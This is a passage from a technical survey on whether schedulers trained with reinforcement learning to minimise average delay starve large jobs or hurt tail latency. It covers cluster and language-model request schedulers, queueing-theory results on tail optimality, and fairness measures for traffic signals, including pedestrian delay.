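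If jobs kept arriving forever at 130% load and short jobs always went first, more than a third of the work in long jobs would never get done, even with perfect packing. Short jobs make up 80% of DeepRM's jobs but only 39% of the work, so at that load they need about half of the cluster, and the long jobs need another 79%. In a finite experiment, the same policy would produce a high but finite slowdown, so DeepRM's results above 100% load don't show whether long jobs were starved or only delayed. Mao and colleagues list the short time horizon among the system's limitations, since the real scheduling problem has no end.

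### Decima and the predictable ending

Mao and colleagues trained Decima to schedule work that keeps arriving. They tested it on a Spark cluster of 25 worker machines, using database queries from a standard benchmark. Job sizes were very uneven, with 23% of the jobs accounting for 82% of the work. On batches of 20 jobs, Decima's average completion time was 21% lower than the best hand-written rule's. With 1,000 jobs arriving at random and a load of about 85%, it was 29% lower.

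Decima beat a tuned form of fair sharing that already favoured small jobs, giving each job a share of machine slots roughly in inverse proportion to its size. This was the only hand-written rule that could keep up with continuous arrivals. Strict shortest-job-first fell behind because it wasted slots by giving them all to the smallest job. Decima gave small jobs extra slots only where they could use them efficiently, and most of its advantage came from finishing those jobs sooner.

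This result required changing how training episodes end. An untrained agent schedules so badly that it soon builds up a backlog it cannot clear, so Mao and colleagues cut the early episodes short and lengthened them as the agent improved. When the agent could predict the end of an episode, it learned to postpone certain large jobs past that point, where they added no further penalty. In live use, which has no such end, the same behaviour left some jobs waiting indefinitely.

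This can happen well below full load. In the earlier example, a one-minute task arrives every 1.25 minutes. Suppose a 10-minute task is also waiting, and the machine can't interrupt a task once it starts. Even if the long task starts at the best time, in a gap between short tasks, it delays the next 39 short tasks by a total of 195 minutes. It also adds 10 task-minutes of penalty while it runs. If it never starts, it adds one task-minute of penalty per minute, so starting it lowers the total penalty only if more than 205 minutes of the episode remain. An agent trained on 200-minute episodes therefore gets the highest reward by never starting it, even though the machine is idle a fifth of the time.

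Mao and colleagues fixed this by drawing the length of each episode at random from an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, so the expected time remaining is the same however long the episode has lasted. The agent can therefore never predict that the end is close enough to safely abandon a large job.

The repair also works only if episodes are long enough on average. A minute of delay t minutes ahead counts only if the episode is still running then. With a mean episode length of m minutes, the probability of this is e^(−t/m), so a random ending reduces the weight of later delay just as discounting does. In the example, starting the long task is worthwhile only if m is above about 185 minutes, which is long enough for roughly 150 short tasks to arrive. Decima's mean episode length grew during training to a few hundred job arrivals.

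### Training on batches

An agent can also learn to starve large jobs if all the jobs in each training episode arrive at the start. In a batch, running the largest job last gives the lowest total delay, and that job can run once the others have finished. Mao and colleagues trained a version of Decima only on batches, and it learned to defer large jobs systematically. When they tested it in simulation with jobs arriving continuously, it starved the large ones as the load rose. Above a load of 65%, its average completion time was worse than that of tuned fair sharing.

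Running short jobs first may not be the whole explanation, because SRPT on a single machine would still finish its large tasks at 70% or 80% load. The batch-trained agent may also have used up the spare capacity by giving jobs more slots than they could use well. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The arrival rate used in training also affects completion times. In another test, jobs arrived every 45 seconds on average. Decima trained at that rate completed jobs in 65 seconds on average, against 91 for tuned fair sharing. A version trained with 75 seconds between arrivals averaged 105 seconds, and one trained on a range of rates averaged 82. These averages cover all jobs, so we can't tell from them which job sizes the mismatch slowed.

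### When large jobs finish sooner as well

Decima's results on an industrial workload are the best evidence that training on average delay need not hurt large jobs. Mao and colleagues took about 20,000 jobs from an Alibaba production cluster, trained Decima on the first half and tested it in simulation on the second. Average completion time was 32% lower than under the next-best scheduler, an adapted version of the hand-written scheduler Graphene. When they grouped the jobs by total work, Decima was faster in every group, although the smallest jobs sped up the most.

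Every group can gain because the competing scheduler wastes capacity or time that a better schedule can recover. When slots of the right size ran out, Decima let small jobs use slots with more memory than they needed, which left some memory unused but cleared the queue faster. In a smaller example with ten queries, Decima also benefited from using slots efficiently. It finished the whole batch 30% sooner than strict shortest-job-first, so even the last job to finish was done earlier.

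This is weaker than a guarantee for large jobs. The figures are averages for each size group, so an individual job may still have waited much longer. They also compare the scheduler with only one rival, so they don't show whether large jobs did better than they would have under equal sharing.

Still, a reward based on average completion time does not always cause starvation. The batch-trained and full versions of Decima had the same objective and faced the same continuous arrivals in testing, but they had trained on different arrivals.

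### Jobs the agent cannot choose

A scheduler can starve a job because the job isn't among its options. A neural network usually takes an input of fixed size, so designers show the agent a limited "window" of the queue. DeepRM's window holds the ten oldest waiting jobs, on the reasoning that a sensible policy would probably prefer those.

Wang and colleagues found that the window can fill up with jobs too big to start at the moment, so the agent has to wait even if smaller jobs further back would fit. They proposed splitting the window between the oldest and the newest jobs, and tested this on a simulated cluster of 256 cores. With a 20-job window, the split cut average waiting time by 49%.

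With a 10-job window, Wang and colleagues got the lowest average wait by showing the agent only the newest jobs. But that agent started fewer of the jobs that needed more than half of the cluster. A job that size rarely fits when it arrives. Once ten newer jobs have joined the queue, it drops out of the window, and the agent can't select it however long it waits. Wang and colleagues advise against using this configuration in a real system.

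The reward included a penalty for the total waiting time of everything in the queue, including these jobs. The paper argues that this penalty, together with showing the agent each visible job's waiting time, prevents starvation. The experiment shows a limit to that argument, because no penalty can make an agent start a job that it has no way to choose. The training set-up may have added to the problem, because each episode ended after the agent had started 1,000 jobs, even if others were still waiting. A big job left in the queue at that point therefore brought no further penalty.

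Giving a scheduler more choices can help large jobs. When Mao and colleagues removed Decima's ability to limit the number of slots per job, Decima gave every free slot to one stage at a time and could not keep up with arriving jobs, even at a load of 55%. When it could set the limit, it wasted less capacity on small jobs and had more left for other jobs.

Leaving machines idle can help either short jobs or large ones. DeepRM did it to keep room for short jobs that had not yet arrived. On a cluster where some jobs need hundreds of machines at once, a scheduler may have to leave machines idle so that a large job can start, because small jobs would otherwise take each machine as it became free.

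### Waits by job size in newer cluster schedulers

Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent breakdown in *MARS*. They replayed a year of jobs from each of two supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. About 30,000 jobs came from Theta, which has 4,360 machines, and 47,000 from the smaller Polaris. They sorted the jobs into four classes by the number of machines requested, so a "large" job is one that requested many machines, whether or not it runs for long.

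Kurkure and colleagues also tested RLScheduler, an established reinforcement-learning system, after retraining it on Theta's 2020 records to minimise bounded slowdown. It did reasonably well on small and medium jobs but much worse on larger ones, particularly on Theta. Its overall waits were the longest on both machines, longer even than when choosing at random among a set of hand-written rules. They attribute this to known problems with training such systems and transferring them to new workloads. The long waits for large jobs may therefore be due as much to a poorly trained policy as to the use of bounded slowdown.

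Their own system, MARS, is not trained. Before each decision, it simulates many possible futures for up to 15 seconds and chooses the action that scores best under a given reward. This makes it useful for studying rewards, since changing the reward requires no retraining. They ran it with one reward for short average waits and another for keeping the machines busy.

With the waiting-time reward, MARS cut the average wait of small jobs by 79% on Theta and 48% on Polaris, and the average wait of medium jobs by 83% and 64%. The baseline was the rule both supercomputers used in production, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits and the more machines it needs. For large jobs, the improvement was mainly in the median wait. The largest class of jobs mostly did worse, with more very long waits, although the paper reports some improvement in its median wait.

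The largest jobs fared worse even though MARS left machines idle to make room for big jobs. The share of jobs that started after such a pause rose with job size, but small and medium jobs did so nearly as often as large ones. Kurkure and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because small and medium jobs make up most of the workload and helping them reduces the average more. When the goal was instead to keep the machines busy, MARS paused less often.

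Other recent evidence is too limited to settle the question. *A Smallest-Need-First Job Scheduling Framework with Adaptive Optimization of Idle Node Counts* (2026) describes an energy-saving scheduler that favours jobs with small requests. Its larger jobs waited roughly as long as they did under first come, first served with small jobs filling the gaps. But one of its two test workloads has only 59 jobs in the largest class, and the other has none. The paper found no obvious extra starvation but could not rule starvation out.

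Zhou (2026), in *A Semantic-Aware Reinforcement Learning Scheduler for Parameterized Deep Learning Jobs*, reports the longest wait but not waits by job size. The trained scheduler assigned neural-network training jobs to 46 simulated graphics processors. With realistic overhead for interrupting jobs, it had the lowest average completion time of eight schedulers, 6,853 seconds against 8,006 for the next best. Its longest wait averaged 3,884 seconds over ten tests, close to the 3,790 under first come, first served and shorter than the 4,647 under shortest job first.

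A learned scheduler can therefore do well on both the average and the longest wait, but two features of the study limit how far this result applies to a permanently running cluster. First, each test has only 50 jobs, so arrivals soon stop, as in DeepRM's experiments, and no job can wait for long behind newer ones. Second, the reward depends mainly on deadlines. The agent receives a bonus or a penalty when a job finishes, and the penalty stops growing once the job is overdue by 1.33 times its original deadline. After that, further waiting doesn't increase the job's own penalty, and a job that never finished would incur no penalty at all.

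### Long requests to language models

Language-model schedulers often learn only to predict how long each answer will be, and a hand-written rule then serves the shortest first. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) trains a model to rank requests by expected length, and adds a waiting threshold so that the system doesn't defer long requests indefinitely. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* calls starvation under high load a well-known problem of shortest-first scheduling, and gradually raises the priority of requests that have waited a long time.

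The second system predicts a range of possible lengths for each answer, and gives extra weight to the longest of those lengths when many requests are waiting. It can therefore move a request back in the queue because the length of its answer is uncertain, even if the answer turns out to be short.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) tests directly for starvation, using a workload in which 90% of requests need about 100 tokens of output and 10% need 6,000. It checks whether long requests that arrive later take longer than earlier ones, as they would if a backlog kept growing. The trend was almost flat, at about 0.0003 seconds per request. At loads below 1, no scheduler in the comparison starved long requests, not even SRPT or shortest job first with exact knowledge of each request's length.

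This agrees with the queueing theory, but the workload is easy on long requests. They account for about 87% of all output tokens, so short requests can use only a small part of the system's capacity. A harder test would have most of the work in short requests. The trend would also be flat if every long request were equally slow, so it shows only that delays are not growing over time.

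## Does a low average protect the slowest tasks?

Service-level objectives, the promises that operators of online services make to customers, typically limit high percentiles of completion time (Harlev, Yu and Scully, 2025, *A Gittins Policy for Optimizing Tail Latency*). For example, an operator might promise that 99% of requests will finish within two seconds. In language-model serving, this limit also determines how much work an operator can accept because, as *Beyond Prediction* points out, the load can rise only until the slowest requests exceed the limit. A scheduler trained on average delay may or may not help meet such an objective.

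### Equal averages, different percentiles

Suppose 100 one-minute tasks arrive at a single machine, three of them at minute 0 and one more at each of the next 97 minutes. The machine can always take the task that has waited longest, or always take the newest.

| Completion time (minutes) | Longest-waiting first | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Median | 3 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 3 | 99 |
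| Longest | 3 | 100 |

Under the newest-first rule, 98 tasks finish within a minute of arriving, but two of the original three wait until arrivals stop. An operator who had promised to finish 99% of tasks within five minutes would break that promise, even though the average is the same and the median is better.

The number of tasks present is the same under both rules at every moment, so the usual delay penalty is the same at every step. Training an agent on that penalty therefore favours neither rule.

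The average and the tail can also change by very different amounts. *PonyTail* (2026) simulated speeding up only the slowest operations in three latency-critical services. Average response time improved by at most 6.5%, but at 95% load the 99.9th percentile improved by 20% in one service and 47% in another.

### Heavy and light tails

Queueing theorists study the tail through P[T > t], the probability that a task's completion time T exceeds a limit t. They usually ask how fast this probability shrinks as t grows. Yu and Scully (2024), in *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1*, give three reasons for this approach: operators care about a range of limits, their promises concern long delays, and optimising for one particular t appears mathematically intractable. However, a result about extremely long delays may not hold at the 99th percentile.

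A policy is *weakly tail-optimal* if, for large t, its P[T > t] is at most a constant c times that of any other policy. It is *strongly tail-optimal* if c is 1. A policy that is only weakly tail-optimal might therefore miss a distant deadline on twice as many tasks as the best policy would.

Which policies qualify depends on the distribution of task sizes. Sizes are *heavy-tailed* if their distribution falls off roughly as a power law. In the usual formal version, for every k > 0,

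P[S > kt] / P[S > t] → k^(−α) as t → ∞

where S is the size of a random task and α is a constant, which must be above 1 for the average size to be finite. If α is 1.5, about 35% of the tasks longer than some large size are more than twice that long. Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2026), in *SPLIT*, cite measurements of web files, Unix processes and data-centre jobs that show heavy tails.

Task sizes are *light-tailed* if very large tasks are exponentially rare. For example, if sizes are exponentially distributed, about one in 22,000 tasks that exceed ten times the average size also exceed twenty times the average. Any distribution with a maximum size is also light-tailed.

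With heavy tails, the usual cause of a long delay is a single enormous task. With light tails, it is what *γ-CounterBoost* (2026) calls a "conspiracy", a long spell in which tasks arrive faster and are larger than expected.

### One server

When task sizes are heavy-tailed, SRPT is the best policy for both the average and the tail. Let T be a task's response time, S its size and ρ the load. No policy on a single server can make P[T > t] shrink faster than P[S > (1 − ρ)t], and SRPT matches that rate. A huge task then takes about 1/(1 − ρ) times its own length. Equal sharing has the same tail and delays huge tasks by the same factor.

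First come, first served does far worse, because one enormous task holds up every task that arrives after it. If α is 1.5, a hundredfold increase in t reduces P[T > t] by a factor of 1,000 under SRPT but only 10 under first come, first served.

These results assume that the server can interrupt a task and resume it later without losing work. Li and colleagues cite a 1988 proof that a policy that can't interrupt tasks can't prevent long delays from building up under heavy tails. DeepRM, the trained cluster scheduler described earlier, could not interrupt tasks, so SRPT's tail guarantee has little bearing on schedulers like it.

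With light-tailed task sizes, SRPT still has the lowest average delay, but the tail of its delay distribution shrinks at the slowest possible rate. Yu and Scully explain why by following one task after it arrives. Under first come, first served, its completion time is the work already in the system plus its own length, and later arrivals make no difference. Under SRPT, the task can skip some of the work already there, but smaller tasks that arrive later can go ahead of it. When sizes are light-tailed, the delay from these later arrivals has a heavier tail than the backlog under first come, first served.

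First come, first served is weakly tail-optimal here. For most common light-tailed distributions, its tail has the form

P[T > t] ≈ Ce^(−γt)

where C is a constant and the decay rate γ is the smallest positive solution of γ = λ(E[e^(γS)] − 1), with λ the arrival rate. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) No policy has a higher decay rate. For exponentially distributed sizes with an average of 1 and a load of 0.8, γ is 0.2 and C is 1. The 99th percentile is then about 23 times the average task length, and the 99.9th is about 35 times.

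### No fixed rule suits both kinds of workload

First come, first served does well when task sizes have light tails and badly when they have heavy ones, and SRPT does the reverse. Wierman and Zwart (2012), in *Is Tail-Optimal Scheduling Possible?*, proved that no policy can be tail-optimal for both kinds of workload if it keeps the server busy whenever there is work, does not know the future and does not learn. To be tail-optimal for both, a policy has to know or learn the distribution of task sizes.

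A learned scheduler adapts to the distribution of task sizes during training, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good result for the slowest tasks. But this adaptation doesn't help them if the reward is average delay and the scheduler knows task sizes. SRPT minimises average delay for every distribution, so the same rule is optimal under that reward whether the distribution's tail is heavy or light.

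When the scheduler doesn't know task sizes, the Gittins policy gives the lowest average. It uses the size distribution and the service each task has already received to estimate which task is likely to finish soon. *When Does the Gittins Policy Have Asymptotically Optimal Response Time Tail* (Scully and van Kreveld, 2023) showed that this policy is always tail-optimal for heavy-tailed sizes. For light-tailed sizes, its decay rate can be the best possible, the worst possible or somewhere in between. For some light-tailed distributions, the Gittins policy is identical to first come, first served, so minimising the average also gives the best decay rate.

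In cases where the Gittins policy has the worst tail, Scully and van Kreveld found that a slightly modified version avoids it while keeping average delay close to optimal.

### Nudge and Boost

For years, researchers thought that first come, first served might be strongly tail-optimal for light-tailed sizes. A policy called Nudge, published in 2021, disproved this by making one small change to first come, first served. It divides tasks into short and long, and lets an arriving short task pass the last task in the queue if that task is long and no other task has passed it. If the long task needs five minutes and the short one needs one, the short task starts five minutes sooner and the long one starts one minute later.

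Nudge has the same decay rate as first come, first served, but a smaller constant C. According to Yu and Scully, a cautious enough version of Nudge makes P[T > t] no higher than under first come, first served for every t, so no percentile gets worse. Later variants let a short task pass several long ones. The best limit on how many it can pass is usually more than one but finite, because giving short tasks too much priority delays the long ones.

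A smaller C doesn't guarantee an improvement at every percentile. *On the stochastic and asymptotic improvement of First-Come First-Served and Nudge scheduling* (2022) gives an example with two types of task, one averaging 1.5 times the length of the other. Every variant tested made extremely long delays rarer, but none improved on first come, first served at all values of t.

Yu and Scully's own policy, Boost, uses exact sizes and arrival times. It treats each task as if it had arrived earlier than it did, by an amount called its boost, and serves tasks in order of these adjusted arrival times. The best boost for a task of size s is

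b(s) = (1/γ) log(1 / (1 − e^(−γs)))

which is larger for shorter tasks. With γ at 0.2, as in the example above, a task of size 1 gets a boost of about 8.5 and a task of size 5 gets about 2.3. The short task therefore goes ahead only if it arrives less than about 6.2 time units after the long one. Under SRPT, it would go ahead however long the other had been waiting, unless the long task was nearly finished.

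With this formula, Boost is strongly tail-optimal on a single server when task sizes are light-tailed. Yu and Scully report that C is up to 50% lower than under first come, first served when task sizes vary moderately, and that the reduction is larger when they vary more. Harlev and colleagues extended the approach to tasks of unknown size.

### Several servers and the SPLIT policy

On one server, time spent on a large task delays the smaller tasks behind it. With several servers, one can run a large task while the others keep serving small ones. Li and colleagues proved that this changes the best policy when task sizes are heavy-tailed. Multiserver SRPT is only weakly tail-optimal, and strong optimality requires giving large tasks some priority.

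Their policy, SPLIT, reserves one server for the largest task. Whenever that server becomes free, it takes the task with the largest original size, even if another server is already working on it, and runs it to the end. The other n − 1 servers follow SRPT. They may still have several large tasks to run, since the reserved server takes only one at a time. SRPT keeps these from blocking small tasks, whereas first come, first served would not.

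SPLIT works only if the other n − 1 servers can carry all the arriving work by themselves while a huge task occupies the reserved one. This requires

ρ < (n − 1)/n

which means a load below 50% for two servers, 67% for three and 90% for ten. Under this condition, P[T > t] / P[S > t] approaches 1 as t grows. No policy can do better, because a task can't finish in less time than its own length.

The benefit comes from using the servers more fully. Suppose a huge task of length S* arrives at a two-server system and leaves after time T*. The servers have 2T* of capacity in that period. They use S* on the huge task and about 2ρT* on small ones. If one server is idle for a fraction p of the time that the huge task is running, a further pS* goes unused. Adding these up gives 2T* = S* + pS* + 2ρT*, so

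T* = (1 + p)S* / (2(1 − ρ))

Under SPLIT, the second server handles small tasks alone and is idle for a fraction 1 − 2ρ of the time, so T* equals S*. For SRPT, Li and colleagues approximate p as 1, reasoning that the huge task runs almost only when it is alone. At a load of 0.4, this makes T* 1.67 times S*.

This approximation probably overstates SRPT's disadvantage at moderate loads, because the huge task can also run beside a single small one. With exponentially distributed small tasks at that load, standard two-server formulas give a T* of about 1.3 times S*, so SPLIT is still faster for the huge task.

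Li and colleagues also simulated ten billion tasks on three servers at a load of 0.5. With α at 1.5, SPLIT had lower 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles than SRPT, but a higher 99th percentile. With α at 2, SPLIT was lower at all three, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference. An operator who makes a promise about the 99th percentile could therefore do worse with a strongly tail-optimal policy.

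### When the servers are busier

Above SPLIT's load limit, one huge task on the reserved server leaves the other servers with more work than they can handle, so small tasks pile up while it runs. Li and colleagues first proposed sending all tasks above a chosen size to one server and the rest to the others. With a well-chosen threshold, this policy comes as close as desired to strong tail optimality but never reaches it. They also tested a version for unknown task sizes, which moves a task to the large-task server if it hasn't finished after running for a set time.

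*DynaSPLIT*, a later paper by the same researchers (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026), solved the remaining problem. A system of n servers at load ρ has a spare capacity of n(1 − ρ) servers, which is 0.8 of a server for ten servers at a load of 0.92. To be strongly tail-optimal, a policy must give a huge task nearly all of this spare capacity. But if the huge task gets all of it, the small tasks have only just enough capacity for their average arrival rate, and any burst leaves a backlog that may not clear.

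DynaSPLIT gives the largest task the spare capacity minus a margin that shrinks as the task's size grows. In the ten-server example, a task of size 1,000 gets about 0.71 of a server and a task of size one million gets about 0.75. The margin can be smaller for a larger task because the task runs longer, so bursts and lulls in the arrival of small tasks have more time to average out.

In simulations of this example and of two servers at a load of 0.55, DynaSPLIT's tail approached the theoretical optimum at long delays. SRPT's tail levelled off above the optimum, and SPLIT's kept getting worse relative to it.

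All of these policies assume that each task runs on one server at a time, so they don't cover clusters where a single job needs hundreds of machines at once. Less is known about systems with several servers and light-tailed task sizes, where Boost is strongly tail-optimal only in the limit as the load approaches 1. In *A Tale of Two Traffics*, Yu, Harlev and colleagues (2025) developed a variant that has the same guarantee and also achieved very good tail results at lighter loads in their tests.

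### Language-model requests

*Beyond Prediction* adapts Boost to language models in a system called UniBoost. The length of an answer is hard to predict, so UniBoost bases each request's boost on how much processing that request has already received. It adjusts γ as it runs, using the gap between the 95th and 99th percentiles of recent completion times.

If a server pauses a half-written answer, it has to keep the intermediate data in scarce graphics memory or compute it again later. UniBoost therefore changes a request's priority only at set points, after 256 tokens, 512, 1,024 and so on. An answer of 10,000 tokens has at most six such points.

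One test compared UniBoost with a version of SRPT that was given the exact length of every answer. Long reasoning tasks made up 70% of the requests, and the rest came from ordinary traffic. UniBoost's 99th percentile of completion time was 35% lower than SRPT's, but its average was 19% higher. The 95th percentiles were almost the same, so nearly all of the benefit went to the slowest few per cent of requests. A scheduler trained to minimise average completion time would have learned to avoid UniBoost's choices in this test.

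In the paper's starvation test, described earlier, no scheduler starved long requests. The test ran on eight graphics processors at a load of about 0.99 and covered UniBoost, SRPT, shortest job first and Sarathi, a widely used scheduler that doesn't rank requests by length.

| Completion time (seconds) | UniBoost | Sarathi | Shortest job first | SRPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests, average | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
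| Short requests, 99th percentile | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.62 | 3.69 |
| Long requests, average | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Long requests, 99th percentile | 200.5 | 199.7 | 206.9 | 196.5 |
| Long requests, longest | 245.9 | 205.5 | 253.9 | 246.3 |

The averages for long requests differ by only 0.2 seconds, but the slowest request took about 48 seconds longer under shortest job first than under Sarathi. Each maximum comes from a single request, so chance may explain some of this gap. The 99th percentile of the time long requests spent paused was 6.6 seconds under Sarathi, 9.1 under UniBoost, 13.3 under shortest job first and 18.6 under SRPT.

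UniBoost has no clear advantage for long requests in this test, and SRPT has the lowest 99th percentile. The similar results for short requests suggest that few requests had to queue for long, despite the high nominal load. If so, starvation was unlikely under any of the schedulers, and the test is weak evidence about a system with a substantial backlog.

*Beyond Prediction* also argues theoretically that UniBoost avoids starvation. In a single-server model with light-tailed request sizes, a request takes at most about as long as it would under first come, first served, plus the time spent on later arrivals that move ahead of it. The paper shows that this extra time is rarely large. The argument doesn't cover batching or limited memory, both of which affect real language-model servers.

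### When average delay is a safe reward

Whether a low average delay also means a low tail delay depends on the task sizes and the number of servers. The table covers schedulers that know task sizes and can interrupt tasks freely.

| | Heavy-tailed sizes | Light-tailed sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One server | SRPT has the lowest average and a strongly optimal tail | SRPT has the lowest average and the worst tail decay; Boost has a strongly optimal tail |
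| Several servers | SRPT's tail is only weakly optimal; SPLIT or DynaSPLIT is strongly optimal, depending on load | Boost is strongly optimal as load approaches 1; the best policy at other loads is unknown |

Average delay is safest as a reward on a single server with heavy-tailed task sizes, because there the policy with the lowest average also makes extremely long delays as rare as any policy can. Large tasks may still wait a long time. At a load of 0.95, a huge task takes about 20 times its own length to finish.

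With light-tailed task sizes on a single server, better training can make the tail worse. If an agent knows task sizes, its policy approaches SRPT as its average delay approaches the minimum, and an agent with a higher average may have a better tail.

With several servers and heavy-tailed task sizes, a policy with a low average delay is less risky for the slowest tasks, because SRPT's tail is within a constant factor of the best possible. That constant can still matter to an operator who promises a 99.9th-percentile delay, because only one task in a thousand may exceed the promised delay.

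It can be hard to tell which kind of workload a system has. A limit on answer length makes a language model's workload light-tailed by definition, but task sizes below the limit may still look like a power law. In that case, the delay at the promised percentile matters more than the formal category, and an operator has to measure it directly in tests long enough to include many of the largest tasks.

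## Whose delay is counted, and is the burden shared fairly?

The 99th percentile of delay doesn't show whose tasks are slowest, so an operator can stay within a promised limit on it even if the same few people's tasks are always in the slowest 1%.

A cluster operator may care more about fairness between users than between tasks of different sizes. Under a shortest-first rule, a user who splits a one-hour job into sixty one-minute jobs gets ahead of a user who submits the same job whole. An average over all tasks also gives the most weight to the users who submit the most tasks. At a road junction, the comparison is usually between groups, such as drivers on the main road and on a side road, or people in cars and people on foot.

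### Four measures of fairness

Suppose a three-lane main road meets a one-lane side road, and both have long queues. Each lane lets 30 vehicles through per minute of green, and changing the lights takes no time. If the main road gets a fraction g of the green time, 90g vehicles a minute leave it and 30(1 − g) leave the side road.

*Maximum slowdown per user* is the average slowdown of the worst-off user:

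max over u of (1/nᵤ) Σⱼ Cⱼ/Tⱼ

where Cⱼ/Tⱼ is the slowdown of task j and the sum runs over user u's nᵤ tasks. In the example, each road counts as one user. Compared with a permanent green light, its queue takes 1/g times as long to clear on the main road and 1/(1 − g) times as long on the side road.

*Jain's index* measures how equal n values are:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)

It is 1 when all the values are equal and 1/n when one user has everything.

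If xᵢ is the number of vehicles that leave road i per minute, *max-min fairness* makes the smallest xᵢ as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. *Proportional fairness* maximises Σ log xᵢ. At that maximum, no reallocation can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

| Main road's share of green | Vehicles per minute (main, side) | Total | Maximum slowdown | Jain's index | Σ log xᵢ |
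|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90, 0 | 90 | unlimited | 0.5 | −∞ |
| 50% | 45, 15 | 60 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.51 |
| 25% | 22.5, 22.5 | 45 | 4 | 1 | 6.23 |

The total is highest if the side road never gets a green light. Max-min fairness and Jain's index both favour giving the main road only 25% of the green time, which makes the two flows equal. Maximum slowdown and proportional fairness favour an even split. Jain's index and maximum slowdown therefore rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Making the flows equal treats the two roads as equal users, even though the main road may carry three times as many drivers.

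Jain's index also doesn't measure how long the delays are, so doubling everyone's wait leaves it unchanged. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) warns that a high index isn't necessarily desirable, because equalising waits can reduce the number of vehicles that get through.

### What traffic-signal rewards count

Most learned traffic signals use a reward based on queue length, delay or pressure. Zheng and colleagues showed that using a queue-length reward is equivalent to minimising average travel time. A delay reward penalises time lost compared with driving through unimpeded, so it also counts slow-moving vehicles. *Pressure* is the total queue on the roads leading into the junction minus the total queue on the roads leading out. Max-Pressure, a hand-written rule, always gives the green light to the movements with the highest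 pressure.

A side road can lose out under any of these rewards. In *FutureLight*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe two vehicles waiting to go north–south and one waiting to go west–east. An agent rewarded for relieving pressure gives the green light to the pair. If new arrivals keep that queue at two or more, the single vehicle may never get a turn, because its weight in the reward doesn't grow as it waits. Raeis and Leon-Garcia criticise queue-length rewards for the same reason.

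If the reward adds up vehicles, a pedestrian's wait counts for nothing, and a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it. In Raeis and Leon-Garcia's simulation, pedestrians are only one of the reasons for a minimum green time.

Counting people instead of vehicles helps only partly. Levinson (2026), in *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data*, points out that minimising everyone's total delay can still leave pedestrians waiting a long time where people in vehicles greatly outnumber them. Sensors are another obstacle, because a crossing button usually records only the first request. An agent that relies on these buttons can't tell one person from a crowd, whatever its reward.

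### Pedestrian delay in Sydney

The most detailed recent figures come from *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, November 2026), a study of 168 Sydney intersections. The study estimates an average delay of 39.8 seconds per pedestrian crossing, against 10.4 seconds per vehicle. The pedestrian figure is based on everyone waiting for the Walk signal. Allowing for people who cross early lowers it to 29.8 seconds.

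Levinson (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, estimates that the average pedestrian delay was between 2.7 and 4.8 times the average vehicle delay, depending on the calibration. The paper infers pedestrian numbers from button records for a single day, 18 September 2018, because the first press tends to come sooner at a busy corner. The signals were already in use, and no learned agent controlled them.

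Although each pedestrian waits longer, vehicles account for more of the total delay. The average site had about 22 pedestrian-hours of delay and 79 vehicle-hours. A reward based on total delay would therefore mostly reflect vehicle delay, even if it counted pedestrians too.

Levinson also calculated the effect of a target wait of at most 30 seconds for the first pedestrian to press the button, with the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles unchanged. Across 95 sites, this would save 440 pedestrian-hours and add 886 vehicle-hours, or 1,063 person-hours at 1.2 people per vehicle. The change would therefore be a loss under a reward that weights everyone's time equally. It would be worthwhile only if a minute of a pedestrian's waiting had more than 2.42 times the weight of a minute of a vehicle occupant's.

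At 29 of the 95 sites, however, both groups saved time, so serving pedestrians sooner there required no judgement about whose time matters more.

### Learned signals and the people who wait longest

Few studies of learned traffic signals report delays for pedestrians. Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to control eight signals along a simulated university campus road. The reward multiplies the number waiting at a signal by the longest wait there, separately for vehicles and pedestrians, and applies a penalty that grows exponentially with each product.

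At twice the recorded traffic, compared with fixed-time signals, the agent cut the average pedestrian wait from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds and the average vehicle wait from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds. Both groups can gain because fixed-time signals give green time even when nobody is there to use it.

The site is an unusually easy case for pedestrians because its recorded demand was 2,223 pedestrians an hour and only 202 vehicles, which gave pedestrians a lot of weight in the reward. Poudel and colleagues didn't train a version without the pedestrian terms, so the experiment doesn't show how much those terms contributed. They also cap the total penalty at 100,000. By their formula, the penalty for ten people at a mid-block crossing reaches that cap once the first of them has waited 12 seconds, and further waiting adds no penalty.

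Raeis and Leon-Garcia compared two versions of the same agent at a single simulated junction. One minimised total waiting, and the other had an extra penalty that grew with the time each vehicle had already waited. The extra penalty greatly reduced both the 95th-percentile wait and the longest wait during training, although the paper shows this only in graphs.

They also trained an agent to be fair between the two roads. Its reward at time t is

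rₜ = −Σₖ qₖ(t) − β|δ(t)|

where qₖ is the queue on approach k and β sets the importance of fairness. The term δ is a running total of the difference between the two roads' flows, each divided by a weight that the designer chooses. It changes only while both roads have traffic, so a road that is empty doesn't build up a claim to later green time. In the test, the main road had a weight of 1.5 and the side road a weight of 1.

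This reward protected the main road. Surges of traffic on the side road disrupted the main road's flow under Max-Pressure and another hand-written rule. The trained agent kept that flow steady, and average waits were lower on both roads.

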